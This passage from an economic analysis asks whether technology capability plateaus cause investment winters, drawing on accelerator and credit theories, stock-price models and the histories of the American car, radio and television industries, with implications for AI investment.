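| 7% | 2% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 53% |

The bottom row shows an industry whose equipment lasts about forty years, as a power station might. Demand keeps growing, but more slowly, and investment still falls by more than half.

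These percentages compare the investment that a given stock of capital requires before and after the slowdown. Compared with actual spending in the last year of fast growth, the falls are smaller, at 60%, 60% and 49%, because the stock has grown in the meantime. The 49% fall just misses the threshold for an investment winter, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight. However, investment stays down for as long as demand is flat.

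After such a fall, an industry may still spend more than it did before the boom. If its capital doubles every year for three years and then stops growing, it has eight times as much to replace.

Investment falls less when equipment is short-lived. If growth of 20% stops, investment falls by 89% if 2.5% of the equipment wears out each year, but by only 44% if 25% does. Much of AI's equipment is short-lived. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion on capital in the last three months of 2025, two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors (CIO Dive, 2026).

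Demand for a product can keep growing after its capabilities plateau, because it can still reach people who have never used it, particularly if its price is falling. A plateau triggers the accelerator effect only if improvements had been bringing in new customers or new uses.

But a plateau can reduce replacement directly. Firms often scrap equipment that still works because its successor is better, and they keep it longer if the successor is no better. Suppose a firm replaces its processors every four years for this reason, though they would run for eight. If processors stopped improving, *d* would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and spending on replacements would eventually halve even in an industry that had not been growing. In the middle row of the table, the total fall would be 90% instead of 80%. This happens only if the equipment itself plateaus. If AI models stopped improving but the processors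 they run on kept improving, firms would still have a reason to replace the processors early.

Several things can weaken or delay the accelerator. A firm with idle machines can serve more customers without buying more equipment, so its investment does not follow demand closely. Managers may think a slowdown is temporary and keep building. The formula also leaves out research, which firms might well increase to try to restart growth.

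### Dependence on outside finance

A firm that pays for expansion out of profits can decide for itself whether to continue, but one that depends on loans or new shares must stop when investors refuse to provide more money, even if its managers still believe in the project.

Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, who wrote about financial crises, put credit at the centre of booms and busts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) summarises their accounts as a sequence in which a change such as a new technology opens up opportunities, credit expands, borrowing becomes speculative, and distress follows. Lenders usually know less about a project than the borrower does, so they ask for collateral, which makes the process fragile. For example, a firm with equipment worth $100 million might borrow $80 million from a bank that lends up to 80% of the equipment's value. If that value falls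 to $90 million, the bank's limit falls to $72 million, and the firm must repay $8 million when it had hoped to borrow more. Selling equipment to raise the money may push prices down further and reduce the value of other borrowers' collateral.

A plateau could start this process by making customers less eager to buy and reducing the value of the equipment that serves them. Higher interest rates could also start it, as could bank losses in an unrelated industry. But a plateau might help borrowers in one way, because equipment holds its value longer and makes better collateral when nothing better is about to replace it.

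The process stops early where firms have enough profits of their own, or where a government is willing to wait. Wang and Chen noted in May 2026 that the AI boom had not involved widespread household borrowing, as a housing boom does. They thought the credit explanation would become relevant if AI firms began to rely heavily on debt, or if the financing became circular.

Lack of money can also cause a plateau, as Leicht argued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of training a leading model at about $500 million, rising to between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation. The computing power used in training has been growing fivefold each year. If companies cut back, progress would depend more on better algorithms. Investors might then take the resulting slowdown as a reason to cut further.

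### Lost capacity

Losing the capacity to build can make an investment winter last longer, though it doesn't explain why the winter begins. Nuclear power is the usual example. When building stops, suppliers close production lines or turn to other products, experienced workers retire or change industries, and fewer students train for the work. The first customers to return have to pay to rebuild all this, so their costs are higher than before the pause. Fewer projects are then worth starting, and orders stay low.

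If an industry forgets what it learned while nobody is building, its costs rise. The learning-rate formula leaves out this effect and predicts that costs will stay the same.

Industries with long-lived equipment are the most exposed to a fall in investment. The accelerator formula applies to a mixture of old and new equipment, with a steady share wearing out. If an industry builds nearly all its plants within ten years and each lasts forty, almost nothing will need replacing for about thirty years after the boom, and suppliers may have no orders. If equipment lasts four years, customers return much sooner. Supply capacity also survives if other industries need the same suppliers and skills.

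### Prices that fall on good news

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) proposes a formal model to explain why share prices often rise and then fall during technological revolutions, without assuming that investors are foolish. In the model, the technology's success causes prices to fall.

The model has a large "old economy" and a tiny "new economy" that tries out an invention. Nobody knows how much the invention would add to productivity if everyone used it, and at first a loss is as likely as a gain. Investors learn by watching the new economy. If their estimate of the gain outweighs the cost and risk of switching, the whole economy adopts the invention permanently. In the main simulations, only about 2% of inventions are adopted this way.

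Good news about the invention raises the profits investors expect from its firms, which makes the shares worth more. But it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the invention, which makes the shares riskier. If an invention used by a few small firms turns out badly, investors who hold many other shares lose little. Once everyone's income depends on it, they cannot avoid the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return and will pay less for the same expected profits. The effect on profits is stronger at first, but the effect on risk becomes stronger as adoption approaches. In the average successful case, the ratio of the new firms' market value to the book value of their assets falls for five years after its peak.

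No one in the model expects the fall. It looks like a regular pattern in hindsight because historians study the inventions that succeeded. Across all the simulated inventions, including the roughly 98% that the economy never adopts, investors on average earn the returns they expected. Pástor and Veronesi looked for evidence in the internet boom. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index became twice as sensitive to movements in the rest of the market, as one would expect if the risk was spreading to the whole economy. They found a similar pattern in American railroad shares before 1857.

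This theory needs no capability plateau. In it a share-price crash arrives together with large-scale adoption, when spending on the technology would presumably be rising. FARFE's *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize*, which honoured the paper, suggested that the same pattern might be emerging in AI shares. (FARFE is a foundation that supports research in financial economics.)

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute that the model produces such a crash. Pástor and Veronesi mostly used a simplified version, in which the economy decides on a single fixed date whether to adopt the technology. They also solved a second version, in which it can adopt at any time, and concluded that the results were very similar. Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code in March 2026 and noticed that the published charts for the second version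 showed only the ratio of market value to book value. That ratio falls before adoption, but the firms' assets grow faster than it shrinks, so share prices rise throughout under the original baseline assumptions.

To explain the difference, they derived an approximation for the share price *M*:

log *M* ≈ *w* × log *M*(never) + (1 − *w*) × log *M*(now).

Here *M*(never) is the share price if the economy never adopts the invention, and *M*(now) is the lower price if it adopts immediately. The weight *w* is the fraction of the model's remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption. Good news can reduce the price only if it makes *w* drop suddenly. This happens when there is a single decision date, because a little good news shortly before that date can change the likely outcome from "never" to "now". When firms can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected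 adoption date forward only a little, and the higher profits outweigh the added risk.

Gutierrez and Ready could still produce a bubble by choosing extreme assumptions, which they consider implausible. They also checked whether rising risk caused the dotcom crash. If it had, share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but profitability fell steeply along with prices. AI firms' profitability and share prices were both still rising at the end of 2025. They admit that this comparison is less conclusive, because nobody can measure how likely investors thought economy-wide adoption was at each moment.

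Their reply makes it less likely that success alone would bring AI shares down. A crash would more probably come with bad news about profits, which a capability plateau could cause.

### When share prices drive building

Both of those papers are about prices, and a winter is about spending. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, connects the two. In Caballero's model the growth rate of capital is

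*ψ* × log *q* − *δ*,

where *q* is the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it, *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out, and *ψ* measures how strongly firms respond to prices. Investors begin by overestimating the return on AI, so *q* is high and firms build quickly. As actual returns come in, investors correct their estimates and *q* falls.

The effect of a correction depends on how much capital firms have already installed. When AI does work that people used to do, income shifts to the owners of capital, who save more of it than workers do. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which makes a much larger stock of capital worth keeping. If firms have installed enough before the correction, the economy settles at this larger stock, with higher wages. Otherwise, it returns to where it started.

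Investment can fall without a capability plateau if returns are lower than investors believed. But a plateau could well change their minds, and it would do more damage early in the building boom than late. Investment falls even in the good outcome, because once capital has reached its new level, firms spend only enough to replace what wears out. By the accelerator principle, a technology could thus go through an investment winter because its build-out had succeeded. The existence of two stable levels of capital depends on the assumption that capital owners save more as they get richer.

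### A network model of boom and bust

In February 2026 Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, published a model in which related technologies stimulate one another. Each technology has a supply *x*, a demand *y*, an investment *z* and a market capacity *u*. With a prime for the rate of change, they evolve as follows:

- Supply: *x*′ = *bz* − *dx*
- Demand: *y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*
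- Investment: *z*′ = *αxy* − *cz*
- Market capacity: *u*′ = *σ* × max(0, Σ*y*(neighbours) − *y*)

Investment adds to supply, which otherwise decays at the rate *d*. Demand recovers towards the market's capacity at a speed set by *r*. The term *αxy* represents sales, which use up demand and attract new investment. Market capacity grows when demand for related technologies is high, at a speed set by the diffusion rate *σ*, and cannot shrink.

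For a single technology with a fixed market, supply, demand and investment settle down if *α* is below about 0.005. Above that, they rise and fall in regular cycles. Linking ten technologies, each to five others, makes the system less stable. With a diffusion rate of 0.005, irregular booms and busts appear when *α* is only 0.001. Two runs that start almost identically soon diverge, which is a sign of chaos, and demand eventually collapses to zero.

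The model's ten technologies are identical, and Roman and Bertolotti chose the numbers to illustrate how the model behaves, not to fit any industry. They mainly compare it with real busts using 6.1 million transactions in non-fungible tokens, which record ownership of digital items. The simulated booms and busts resemble that market's, but this is weak evidence because many other models also produce irregular curves.

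The model leaves out profits, lenders and expectations. It also uses *α* both for how readily supply meets demand and for how strongly sales attract investment, so it cannot distinguish overinvestment from products that sell easily. Its most serious omission for the question of plateaus is capability. In a simpler version without investment, *y* can stand for performance, production or demand, and a technology levels off until neighbouring technologies restart its growth. The full version adds investment, but *y* then stands only for demand, and no variable measures how good the technology is. Busts in the full version occur while market capacity is still growing, so a plateau does not cause them.

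Roman and Bertolotti conclude that another AI winter is plausible but not inevitable, and they give no date. Their model is uncalibrated, so it could hardly support a stronger conclusion. Their advice to share knowledge more widely fits the simpler version of the model, where faster diffusion prolongs growth, better than the full version, where too much diffusion causes the busts. They try to reconcile the two by recommending many links between technologies but few dominant hubs, because hubs made the simulated system less stable.

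### Installation, crash and deployment

The best-known historical theory comes from Carlota Perez's 2002 book, which describes five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, each with two main periods. In the "installation" period, financiers invest heavily in new firms and infrastructure, and share prices rise far above what profits justify. After a crash, governments and businesses adapt their rules and habits to the technology, and a "deployment" period begins. The technology then brings its greatest benefits as it spreads through the economy, building on the firms and infrastructure left from the boom.

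Wang and Chen apply this scheme to AI, which they regard as a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. The main criticism of the scheme is that it relies on hindsight. Pástor and Veronesi point out that people who study revolutions already know that the revolutions took place. Perez's five revolutions include no technology that crashed and never recovered, so an investor cannot use the scheme just after a crash to predict whether deployment will follow. Pástor and Veronesi also argue that a rise and fall in prices does not prove that investors were irrational.

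In Perez's theory, the crash comes when financial investment has grown too far beyond profits, so it does not need a capability plateau either. The plateau comes decades later, when a mature technology has few improvements left and its markets are saturated. Its owners still earn profits but have run out of good ways to reinvest them, so they invest elsewhere and help fund the next technological revolution. The old technology then loses investment because a newer one offers a better return.

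## Automobiles: a shakeout of makers in a growing industry

Between 1909 and 1941 the number of American carmakers fell from 272 to 9, while their annual car sales rose about thirtyfold. Most of the makers had gone before the Great Depression began, and car sales set a record in 1929. Buyers also began to run out during this period, and sales collapsed in the Depression, which can make the loss of makers look like part of a maturing technology's decline.

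### How many makers there were

The figures of 272 and 9 come from *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001), which uses a list of every make of car sold commercially in the United States from 1895 to 1966. It dates each firm's entry and exit by the first and last years in which the firm produced cars for sale. Of the 725 firms that entered, 82 did so in 1907 and just 15 in the 44 years after 1922. Only about 6% of the firms left by merging with another carmaker or selling out to one.

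Raff and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, counted makers differently, using the specification tables that trade journals printed at the time of the New York Auto Show. These tables left out firms too small to advertise there. The table shows their count beside sales figures from Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*.

| Year | Makers in the show tables | Cars sold by factories | Average wholesale value |
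|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 224 | 181,000 | $1,188 |
| 1916 | 121 | 1,525,500 | $604 |
| 1920 | 126 | 1,905,500 | $949 |
| 1926 | 61 | 3,692,300 | $706 |
| 1930 | 45 | 2,787,400 | $590 |
| 1940 | 21 | 3,717,300 | $638 |

The last column is the total value of cars sold divided by the number sold. It is not adjusted for inflation, and inflation explains much of the jump in 1920. The earlier fall owes a great deal to Ford's Model T. Ford began to mass-produce the car in 1913, and by 1917 it made up more than 40% of American cars, according to *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025).

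Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's cars in 1911 and over 60% in the 1920s. With Chrysler, they made over 80% after 1930. An investor who picked a carmaker at random in 1909 would probably have lost their money, yet the industry's annual sales grew from $159 million that year to $2,790 million in 1929.

### Why most of the makers disappeared

Klepper's explanation is that large firms gain more from cutting their costs. In his model, firm *i* has an average cost of

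*c*ᵢ = *c* − *a*ᵢ × *g*(*r*ᵢ),

where *c* is a cost common to all firms, *r*ᵢ is what the firm spends on research, *g* is the saving that research brings (with diminishing returns), and *a*ᵢ measures how good the firm is at it. Rivals copy every improvement after one period, so a firm has to earn back its research spending quickly, and on its own output. Knocking $10 off the cost of a car is worth $1 million a year to a firm that makes 100,000 cars but only $10,000 to a firm that makes 1,000. The larger firm therefore does more research, earns a higher margin and grows faster. Because rapid growth is expensive, a late entrant cannot simply catch up. Total output rises and the price falls until no newcomer can make a profit, and then the smallest and least capable firms leave, one after another. This can happen without any single great invention, and without a fall in demand.

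In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994) proposed that one major innovation sets off the shakeout. In their model, an invention creates the industry, and a later innovation, the "refinement", raises the size at which a firm is most efficient. Firms that master the refinement expand, which lowers the price and forces many of the others out. Jovanovic and MacDonald fitted the model to American tyre makers, whose numbers fell from 278 in 1922 to 122 in 1929 while output grew. They identified the refinement as the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine that mixes rubber with chemicals.

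Ford's mass production, the obvious candidate for a refinement in cars, came too late and cannot have started the shakeout. Ford introduced it at the end of 1913 and was at first the only firm to use it. By 1914 the number of makers in the show tables had already dropped from 224 to 140. Mass production may well have hastened the later exits.

The ages at which firms failed provide a sharper test of whether a single event caused the shakeout. Klepper's model implies that early entrants' survival advantage should grow with age, because a head start in size is worth more the longer a firm has had to build on it. If a single event were the cause, the advantage should have appeared while firms were young and then faded. Klepper divided the carmakers into those that entered by 1904, from 1905 to 1909, and later. Their survival rates were about the same until age seven and then diverged. At age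 15, the yearly risk of exit was 76% lower for the earliest group than for the latest, and 48% lower for the middle group. By age 25, the gaps had widened to 90% and 67%.

Firms were also more likely to fail if their founders had no background in cars or a related trade, and tended to last if their founders had worked for long-lived carmakers. Size was therefore only part of the advantage, though Klepper's model does allow for founders' experience through *a*ᵢ.

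Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared theories of this kind across cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. Buenstorf and Klepper (2009), in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, later re-examined tyres, the case on which Jovanovic and MacDonald had relied. They searched 12,610 American tyre patents for signs that tyre makers had struggled to master the Banbury mixer. Only 17 patents mentioned it, of which 15 were for Banbury's own inventions and none belonged to a tyre maker. The mixer's manufacturer sold it in several sizes and helped customers install it. The cord tyre, which used parallel threads instead of woven fabric and lasted much longer, was a harder problem, and tyre makers took out 65 patents that mentioned it. Firms making cord tyres in 1920 had a yearly exit rate 52% lower than other firms, and the largest cord tyre makers were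 the least likely to exit.

Patents show which innovations were difficult, but even a machine that anyone can buy might raise the efficient size of a factory. Buenstorf and Klepper answer that the leading tyre firms were far larger than efficient production required. But they also give a large role to one innovation, the cord tyre, so the two sides are closer on tyres than they first appear, while for cars the evidence favours Klepper.

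A third theory, which the Open University's *Live fast, die young* applies to cars, is that the shakeout happened when makers settled on a standard product and then turned from designing it to improving how they made it. This timing is wrong for tyres at least, since patents on production methods were rising steeply by the early 1910s, about ten years before the shakeout.

In all three theories, firms fail because rivals improve the product or how they make it, so a shakeout is poor evidence of a plateau. The car shakeout began when cars were improving at the fastest rate that Raff and Trajtenberg recorded.

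### Saturation in the 1920s

Long before the car market was full, people predicted that it soon would be. *This Astounding Car for $1,500* (2015), a history of car advertising, describes executives worrying about saturation within a few years of 1906, when there were about 106,000 cars in the country. In *America's Motor Car Limit*, a newspaper report of January 1927, a speaker at a trade show recalled that experts had talked of approaching saturation in 1921, and that registrations had since doubled. He expected 40 million vehicles within fifteen years. The country had about 33 million by then, and passed 40 million in 1948, after a war in which factories almost stopped making cars.

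Still, the market changed in the mid-1920s. The number of registered cars grew by 24% in 1923 but by only 5% in 1927, according to Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type*. Subtracting the growth in registrations from factory sales gives a rough estimate of how many sales replaced cars that had gone out of use. This estimate is somewhat too high because factory sales include exports.

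| Year | Cars sold (millions) | Change in cars registered (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 3.62 | +2.55 | 1.08 |
| 1925 | 3.74 | +2.04 | 1.69 |
| 1926 | 3.69 | +1.79 | 1.91 |
| 1927 | 2.94 | +0.93 | 2.01 |
| 1929 | 4.46 | +1.76 | 2.70 |
| 1930 | 2.79 | −0.09 | 2.87 |
| 1932 | 1.10 | −1.49 | 2.60 |

By this estimate, replacements made up 30% of sales in 1923 and passed half in 1926. The Nelson Evening Mail (1927), a New Zealand newspaper, gave a higher share for 1926, 63%, but also reported that it was the first year in which replacements outnumbered sales to new buyers.

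As first-time buyers became scarcer, manufacturers tried to persuade owners to replace cars that still ran. From 1925 Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, insisted that its five car divisions all bring out new models every year, according to EBSCO's history of the industry. Shimokawa (1968) also links regular model changes to the shift from a growth market to a replacement market. Motorists were soon trading in cars after only 10 to 15% of their working life, according to *The Yearly Model*, a 1929 newspaper article. The article reported sales of about 5 million used cars a year, against about 3.5 million new ones. Dealers had to accept 3.15 million used cars as trade-ins to sell those new ones. Households that wanted only basic transport could buy a used car, so used cars competed with cheap new ones.

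Credit let people buy cars they could not pay for at once. In the mid-1920s, Time magazine estimated that Americans bought about 90% of cheap cars and half of expensive ones on instalments. Lenders had lent about a billion dollars in a year to buyers of new cars from dealers. The fifty leading car-finance companies lost only 0.2% on such loans in 1924, but that record came from years when most borrowers kept their jobs.

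None of this produced a lasting fall in sales before the Depression. Time reported that sales in 1927 were lower than in any of the four previous years, but Ford was then switching from the Model T to the Model A. Sales recovered in 1928 and reached a record in 1929. Growth in ownership had slowed, but so many more cars were on the road that replacement demand, an often overlooked part of the accelerator principle, made up for it.

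### The Depression's share of the collapse

Factories sold 4.46 million cars in 1929 and 1.10 million in 1932, a fall of 75%. Saturation cannot explain a fall that large. If ownership had stopped growing in 1929 and Americans had kept replacing cars at the same rate, sales would have fallen 39%, to about 2.7 million. Sales fell by roughly that much in 1930. They fell another 60% over the next two years because owners were scrapping cars or taking them off the road without buying new ones. The number of registered cars fell by 11% between 1929 and 1933.

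Even the first part of the fall was not all due to saturation. Registrations had grown by 8% in 1929, faster than in either of the two years before, and stopped growing suddenly when the slump came. They passed their 1929 level in 1936 and were nearly double it by the end of 1951. Registrations would not have grown like this if the market had been full in 1929, though the market's dependence on replacements probably left it more exposed to the slump.

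Evidence on the industry's spending on factories is less direct. The industry had 58% as many plants in 1933 as in 1929. Bresnahan and Raff (1991), in *Intra-Industry Heterogeneity and the Great Depression*, found that the plants that closed differed from those that survived. But among the survivors, production did not seem to shift towards lower-cost producers, so the slump did not simply weed out inefficient plants. With so much capacity idle, carmakers had little reason to build more, and their spending on new plant very probably fell by more than half. It is less clear how long spending stayed low. Car sales were below half their 1929 level from 1931 to 1934, recovered to 3.93 million in 1937, and then almost halved in the recession of 1938. They did not pass the 1929 record until 1949.

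### Whether cars stopped improving

Raff and Trajtenberg came closest to measuring this. They collected prices and specifications for over 11,000 versions of cars on sale between 1906 and 1940, and estimated how much of each car's price reflected its length, engine size and mechanical parts such as the clutch and brakes. They used this to calculate what a car of constant quality would have cost in each year. In 1993 dollars, the price fell from $52,640 in 1906 to $12,160 in 1918 and $7,896 in 1930. It was slightly higher in 1940, at $8,107. They linked their figures to a later series that runs to 1983, and found that most of the decline had come before the 1920s.

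So buyers got better value very quickly at first and much more slowly after about 1930. The price for a given quality can plateau like this while the best cars continue to improve. Hydraulic brakes, for instance, spread to nearly all models by the end of the 1930s. Raff and Trajtenberg separately estimated the average quality of the models on sale, which was flat between 1914 and 1924 because makers were bringing out smaller and simpler cars for people who could not afford the old ones. Yearly sales rose almost sixfold in that time.

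Their method does not capture reliability or safety, which they considered too hard to quantify. Tyre life gives some idea of reliability. Buenstorf and Klepper report that a tyre lasted about 2,000 miles in 1905, 5,000 in 1920 and 15,000 in 1930. Fuel economy can understate technical progress, because a manufacturer can use a better engine to make a car faster or heavier instead of more economical. Knittel (2012), in *Automobiles on steroids*, allowed for these trade-offs and found continued progress after 1980, some of which did not show up in miles per gallon.

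The clearest plateau was in a single product, Ford's Model T, which kept the same basic design, with minor variations, until 1927. For years this did Ford no harm, because mass production kept lowering the price and millions of people had never owned a car. Around 1924 Chevrolet became a serious competitor at the cheap end of the market, and buyers began to prefer less spartan cars. The plateau hurt Ford's sales and led the company to invest more, because it had to develop and tool up for the Model A. But Ford's customers could buy better cars from other makers, so the case does not show what they would have done if all cars had stopped improving.

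Yearly car sales rose from 5.1 million in 1949 to 9.3 million in 1965, while value for money was improving only slowly. None of these studies records what carmakers spent on research or new plant in those years, but an industry selling almost twice as many cars is unlikely to have halved its investment for long.

### The four questions

On this evidence, cars did not plateau in every respect, though the price of a given quality stopped falling in about 1930. Real investment probably fell by at least half in the early 1930s, and it may have stayed low long enough to count as a winter. But the slump began before the price levelled off, which is the wrong order for the argument that plateaus cause winters. Raff and Trajtenberg's constant-quality price was still falling by about 10% every two years when the slump arrived. The Depression alone can explain the fall in investment, though slower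 growth in a maturing market made the industry somewhat more vulnerable to it.

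## Radio and television: share prices, sales and saturated markets

In January 1926 a share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio maker, patent holder and broadcaster, cost $43 on the New York Stock Exchange. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, it reached $568 in September 1929, then fell 97% to $15 in 1932. Even counting dividends, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when RCA earned more from television than from radio. Yet the number of American homes with a radio rose from 4.5 million in 1926 to 18.5 million in 1932.

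Goldfarb and Kirsch's prices are for RCA shares as they were before the 1929 stock split. Radio Annual (1938) lists the new shares at a high of about $115 in 1929 and a low of $2.50 in 1932. RCA earned $1.59 per new share in 1929, so buyers at the peak paid about 72 times the year's earnings. That price made sense only if RCA's profits were going to grow enormously, but for most of the 1920s nobody knew which part of the radio business would be profitable.

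### Who would profit from radio

Yearly radio sales grew from about $2 million in 1920 to $350 million in 1924, according to trade estimates in *The Merchandising of Radio* (1925). The United States had 30 stations in June 1922 and 576 by December. But listeners paid nothing for the programmes, and it was unclear who would pay for them. Some department stores ran stations to attract shoppers. RCA began broadcasting to give people a reason to buy its radios. As Goldfarb and Kirsch point out, investors could put money into stations, radio makers or makers of transmitting equipment, but they didn't know which would do well.

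Making radios was the easiest business to enter. It took little capital, and profit margins were high from 1924 to 1926. One firm in Davenport, Iowa, began in a partner's cellar, spent $3,000 on a backyard workshop, and was soon supplying the mail-order company Montgomery Ward. Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* gives an engineer's count of the makers, which fell from 215 in 1925 to 72 in 1927. Of the 258 firms that entered in 1925, only five survived to 1934.

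This shakeout came well before RCA's share price peaked, and the value of radio sales more than doubled between 1925 and 1928. Most of the failed makers had gone out of business before RCA won a court ruling in 1927 that secured its control of the essential patents. Other makers then had to pay RCA 7.5% of their selling price, which brought it about $7 million in 1929. But they were quicker than RCA to bring out new models and better at selling them. Their competition and the Depression reduced RCA's profits almost to nothing.

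By 1938 most of RCA's earnings came from advertising sold by its subsidiary, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC). Someone who bought RCA shares in 1929 could have been right about radio's future and the value of RCA's patents, and still have waited thirty years to get their money back.

### Radio sales in the Depression

Yearly figures for radio makers' spending on factories and research are missing, so this section uses sales as a proxy for investment. Sales do reflect spending by listeners, which *Radio Markets of the World, 1930* (Batson, 1930) put at 98% of the $1.5 billion invested worldwide in broadcasting and reception as of November 1929. However, makers' own investment probably fell further than their sales, because factories were standing idle.

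The sales figures below come from Caldwell's *Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949* (1950). The counts of homes and stations come from the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*.

| Year | Homes with radio (millions) | Stations | Radios sold (millions) | Value of sales ($ millions) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0.06 | 30 | 0.1 | 5 | $50 |
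| 1924 | 1.3 | 530 | 1.5 | 100 | $67 |
| 1926 | 4.5 | 528 | 1.8 | 200 | $114 |
| 1928 | 8.0 | 677 | 3.3 | 400 | $122 |
| 1929 | 10.3 | 606 | 4.4 | 600 | $136 |
| 1930 | 13.8 | 618 | 3.8 | 300 | $78 |
| 1931 | 16.7 | 612 | 3.4 | 225 | $66 |
| 1932 | 18.5 | 604 | 3.0 | 140 | $47 |
| 1934 | 20.4 | 593 | 4.1 | 215 | $53 |
| 1936 | 22.9 | 656 | 8.2 | 450 | $55 |
| 1938 | 26.7 | 743 | 6.0 | 210 | $35 |
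| 1940 | 28.5 | 847 | 11.8 | 450 | $38 |

The value of radio sales fell by 77% between 1929 and 1932, while consumer prices fell by only about a fifth. The value of sales stayed below half its 1929 level until 1935. If makers' investment followed the value of their sales, radio had an investment winter. But the number of radios sold fell by only a third and passed the 1929 record in 1935. Unlike cars, radios became so much cheaper that millions of families bought their first one during the slump.

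RCA (1930) blamed its lower earnings that year on consumers' loss of purchasing power, falling prices, and manufacturers who had to sell off large unsold stocks. Saturation cannot have been the main cause, because well under half of American homes had a radio in 1929. RCA was still enlarging its factory at Camden, New Jersey, in 1930, after its share price had crashed.

By the mid-1930s the radio trade expected to depend on replacements. A writer in Radio Today assumed that people would replace a radio every five years and predicted normal sales of 4.9 million a year, only half a million of them to new families. But makers sold 8.2 million in 1936. According to Time's *Who Listens*, 28 million of the country's 33 million homes had a radio by about 1940, and Americans were also using 10.5 million extra sets and 6.5 million car radios. Annual car radio sales rose from 34,000 in 1930 to 1.7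 million in 1940. Between 1934 and 1940 about 8 million more homes acquired a radio, while makers sold about 50 million sets, including exports. Most sales were therefore replacements or additional sets, and the market was still growing.

### Whether radios stopped improving

By about 1930 a radio could run from the mains, pick up distant stations and no longer made neighbours' radios squeal, as early sets had. Maclaurin thought that the major technical advances in the ordinary home radio were over for the time being, and that from 1928 to 1941 selling and cheaper production mattered more than research. Benjamin Abrams, of the radio maker Emerson, recalled that the sales department wanted something new to talk about every year, and that the engineers supplied it but had little encouragement to try anything radical. Executives at Philco, by then RCA's largest rival, thought the improvements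 had been more important than that.

By the end of 1933 the inventor Edwin Armstrong had a working system of frequency modulation (FM), which removed most of the static from radio reception. RCA tested it but declined to bring it to the public, so Armstrong spent at least $700,000 of his own money promoting it. In 1941 there were still only 34 FM stations. Reception therefore improved little for most listeners during the 1930s, though radio sets became smaller and cheaper.

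If this counts as a capability plateau, it lasted about a decade, and sales grew through most of it. The number of radios sold each year nearly quadrupled between 1932 and 1940. The plateau and the fall in sales began at about the same time, so their timing does not show which caused the other. But sales recovered from 1933 onwards while the plateau continued, so the plateau probably did not cause the fall. The Depression alone can explain both the fall and the recovery. In another recession in 1938, the value of sales dropped by more than half, but most of it returned the next year.

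### RCA's television research after the crash

RCA's spending on television shows more directly how a share-price crash affected development. From 1929 to 1932 the industry expected to start selling television at any moment. By 1932 RCA had about sixty people working on it under the engineer Vladimir Zworykin. Managers then reviewed the results and decided that a commercial service was still years away. A picture tube that lasted 1,000 hours cost about $75, and a complete set with a crude picture would have cost $500 to $1,000. In the following years Zworykin's group had about ten people.

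RCA made its first losses in 1932 and 1933, according to Hagley's *Who Was David Sarnoff?*. These losses may well have influenced the decision, but the staff cuts came about three years after the share-price crash, and the work continued. By May 1935 the laboratory was producing a picture of 343 lines, up from 40 several years earlier. RCA then began building a new television transmitter on the Empire State Building.

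RCA later reported to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, that it had spent $9.25 million on television from 1930 to 1939. It spent $2.65 million on research and advanced development, $2.1 million on patents and about $2.2 million on preparing for manufacture. The rest went on programmes and a field test in New York. These figures are totals for the decade, so they do not show how far spending fell after 1932.

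Philo Farnsworth had developed a rival electronic television system, and his company's accounts list development spending by year. Philco stopped supporting his work in 1932. His company's own development spending fell from $93,000 that year to $47,000 in 1934, then rose to $143,000 in 1937.

RCA's television research went through a small winter, judging by the number of staff. Managers cut back when a product they had expected to sell soon turned out to be further off. The pictures were improving quickly, so a capability plateau did not cause the cut. RCA could afford to keep a smaller group going because it had income from royalties and broadcasting and could retain its earnings. It paid no dividend on its common shares until December 1937. Time's *The General* attributes this to RCA's head, David Sarnoff, who preferred to put the money into research.

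RCA had spent $50 million on television, including facilities, by the late 1940s, according to its own magazine, Radio Age (1949). It must have spent roughly four fifths of that after 1939, when it first had something to sell.

### Television, the freeze on stations and the slump of 1951

The American government halted production of civilian radios from April 1942 to October 1945. Radio makers produced 16 million sets in 1946, more than in 1941. They had spent the war making equipment for the armed forces, so they still had factories and workers.

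Television sales took off soon afterwards. The figures for homes and for sets made are from the Census Bureau, and those for colour sets are from Reitan's *Early Color Television Receiver Production*. It is unclear whether the Census Bureau's production figures include colour sets, but too few were made before 1962 to make much difference.

| Year | Television sets made (thousands) | Homes with television (millions) | Colour sets made (thousands) |
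|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 179 | 0.01 | – |
| 1948 | 975 | 0.2 | – |
| 1949 | 3,000 | 0.9 | – |
| 1950 | 7,464 | 3.9 | – |
| 1951 | 5,385 | 10.3 | – |
| 1952 | 6,096 | 15.3 | – |
| 1953 | 7,216 | 20.4 | – |
| 1954 | 7,347 | 26.0 | 5 |
| 1955 | 7,757 | 30.7 | 20 |
| 1956 | 7,387 | 34.9 | 90 |
| 1957 | 6,399 | 38.9 | 85 |
| 1958 | 4,920 | 41.9 | 80 |
| 1959 | 6,349 | 44.0 | 90 |
| 1960 | 5,708 | 45.8 | 120 |
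| 1961 | 6,178 | 47.2 | 140 |
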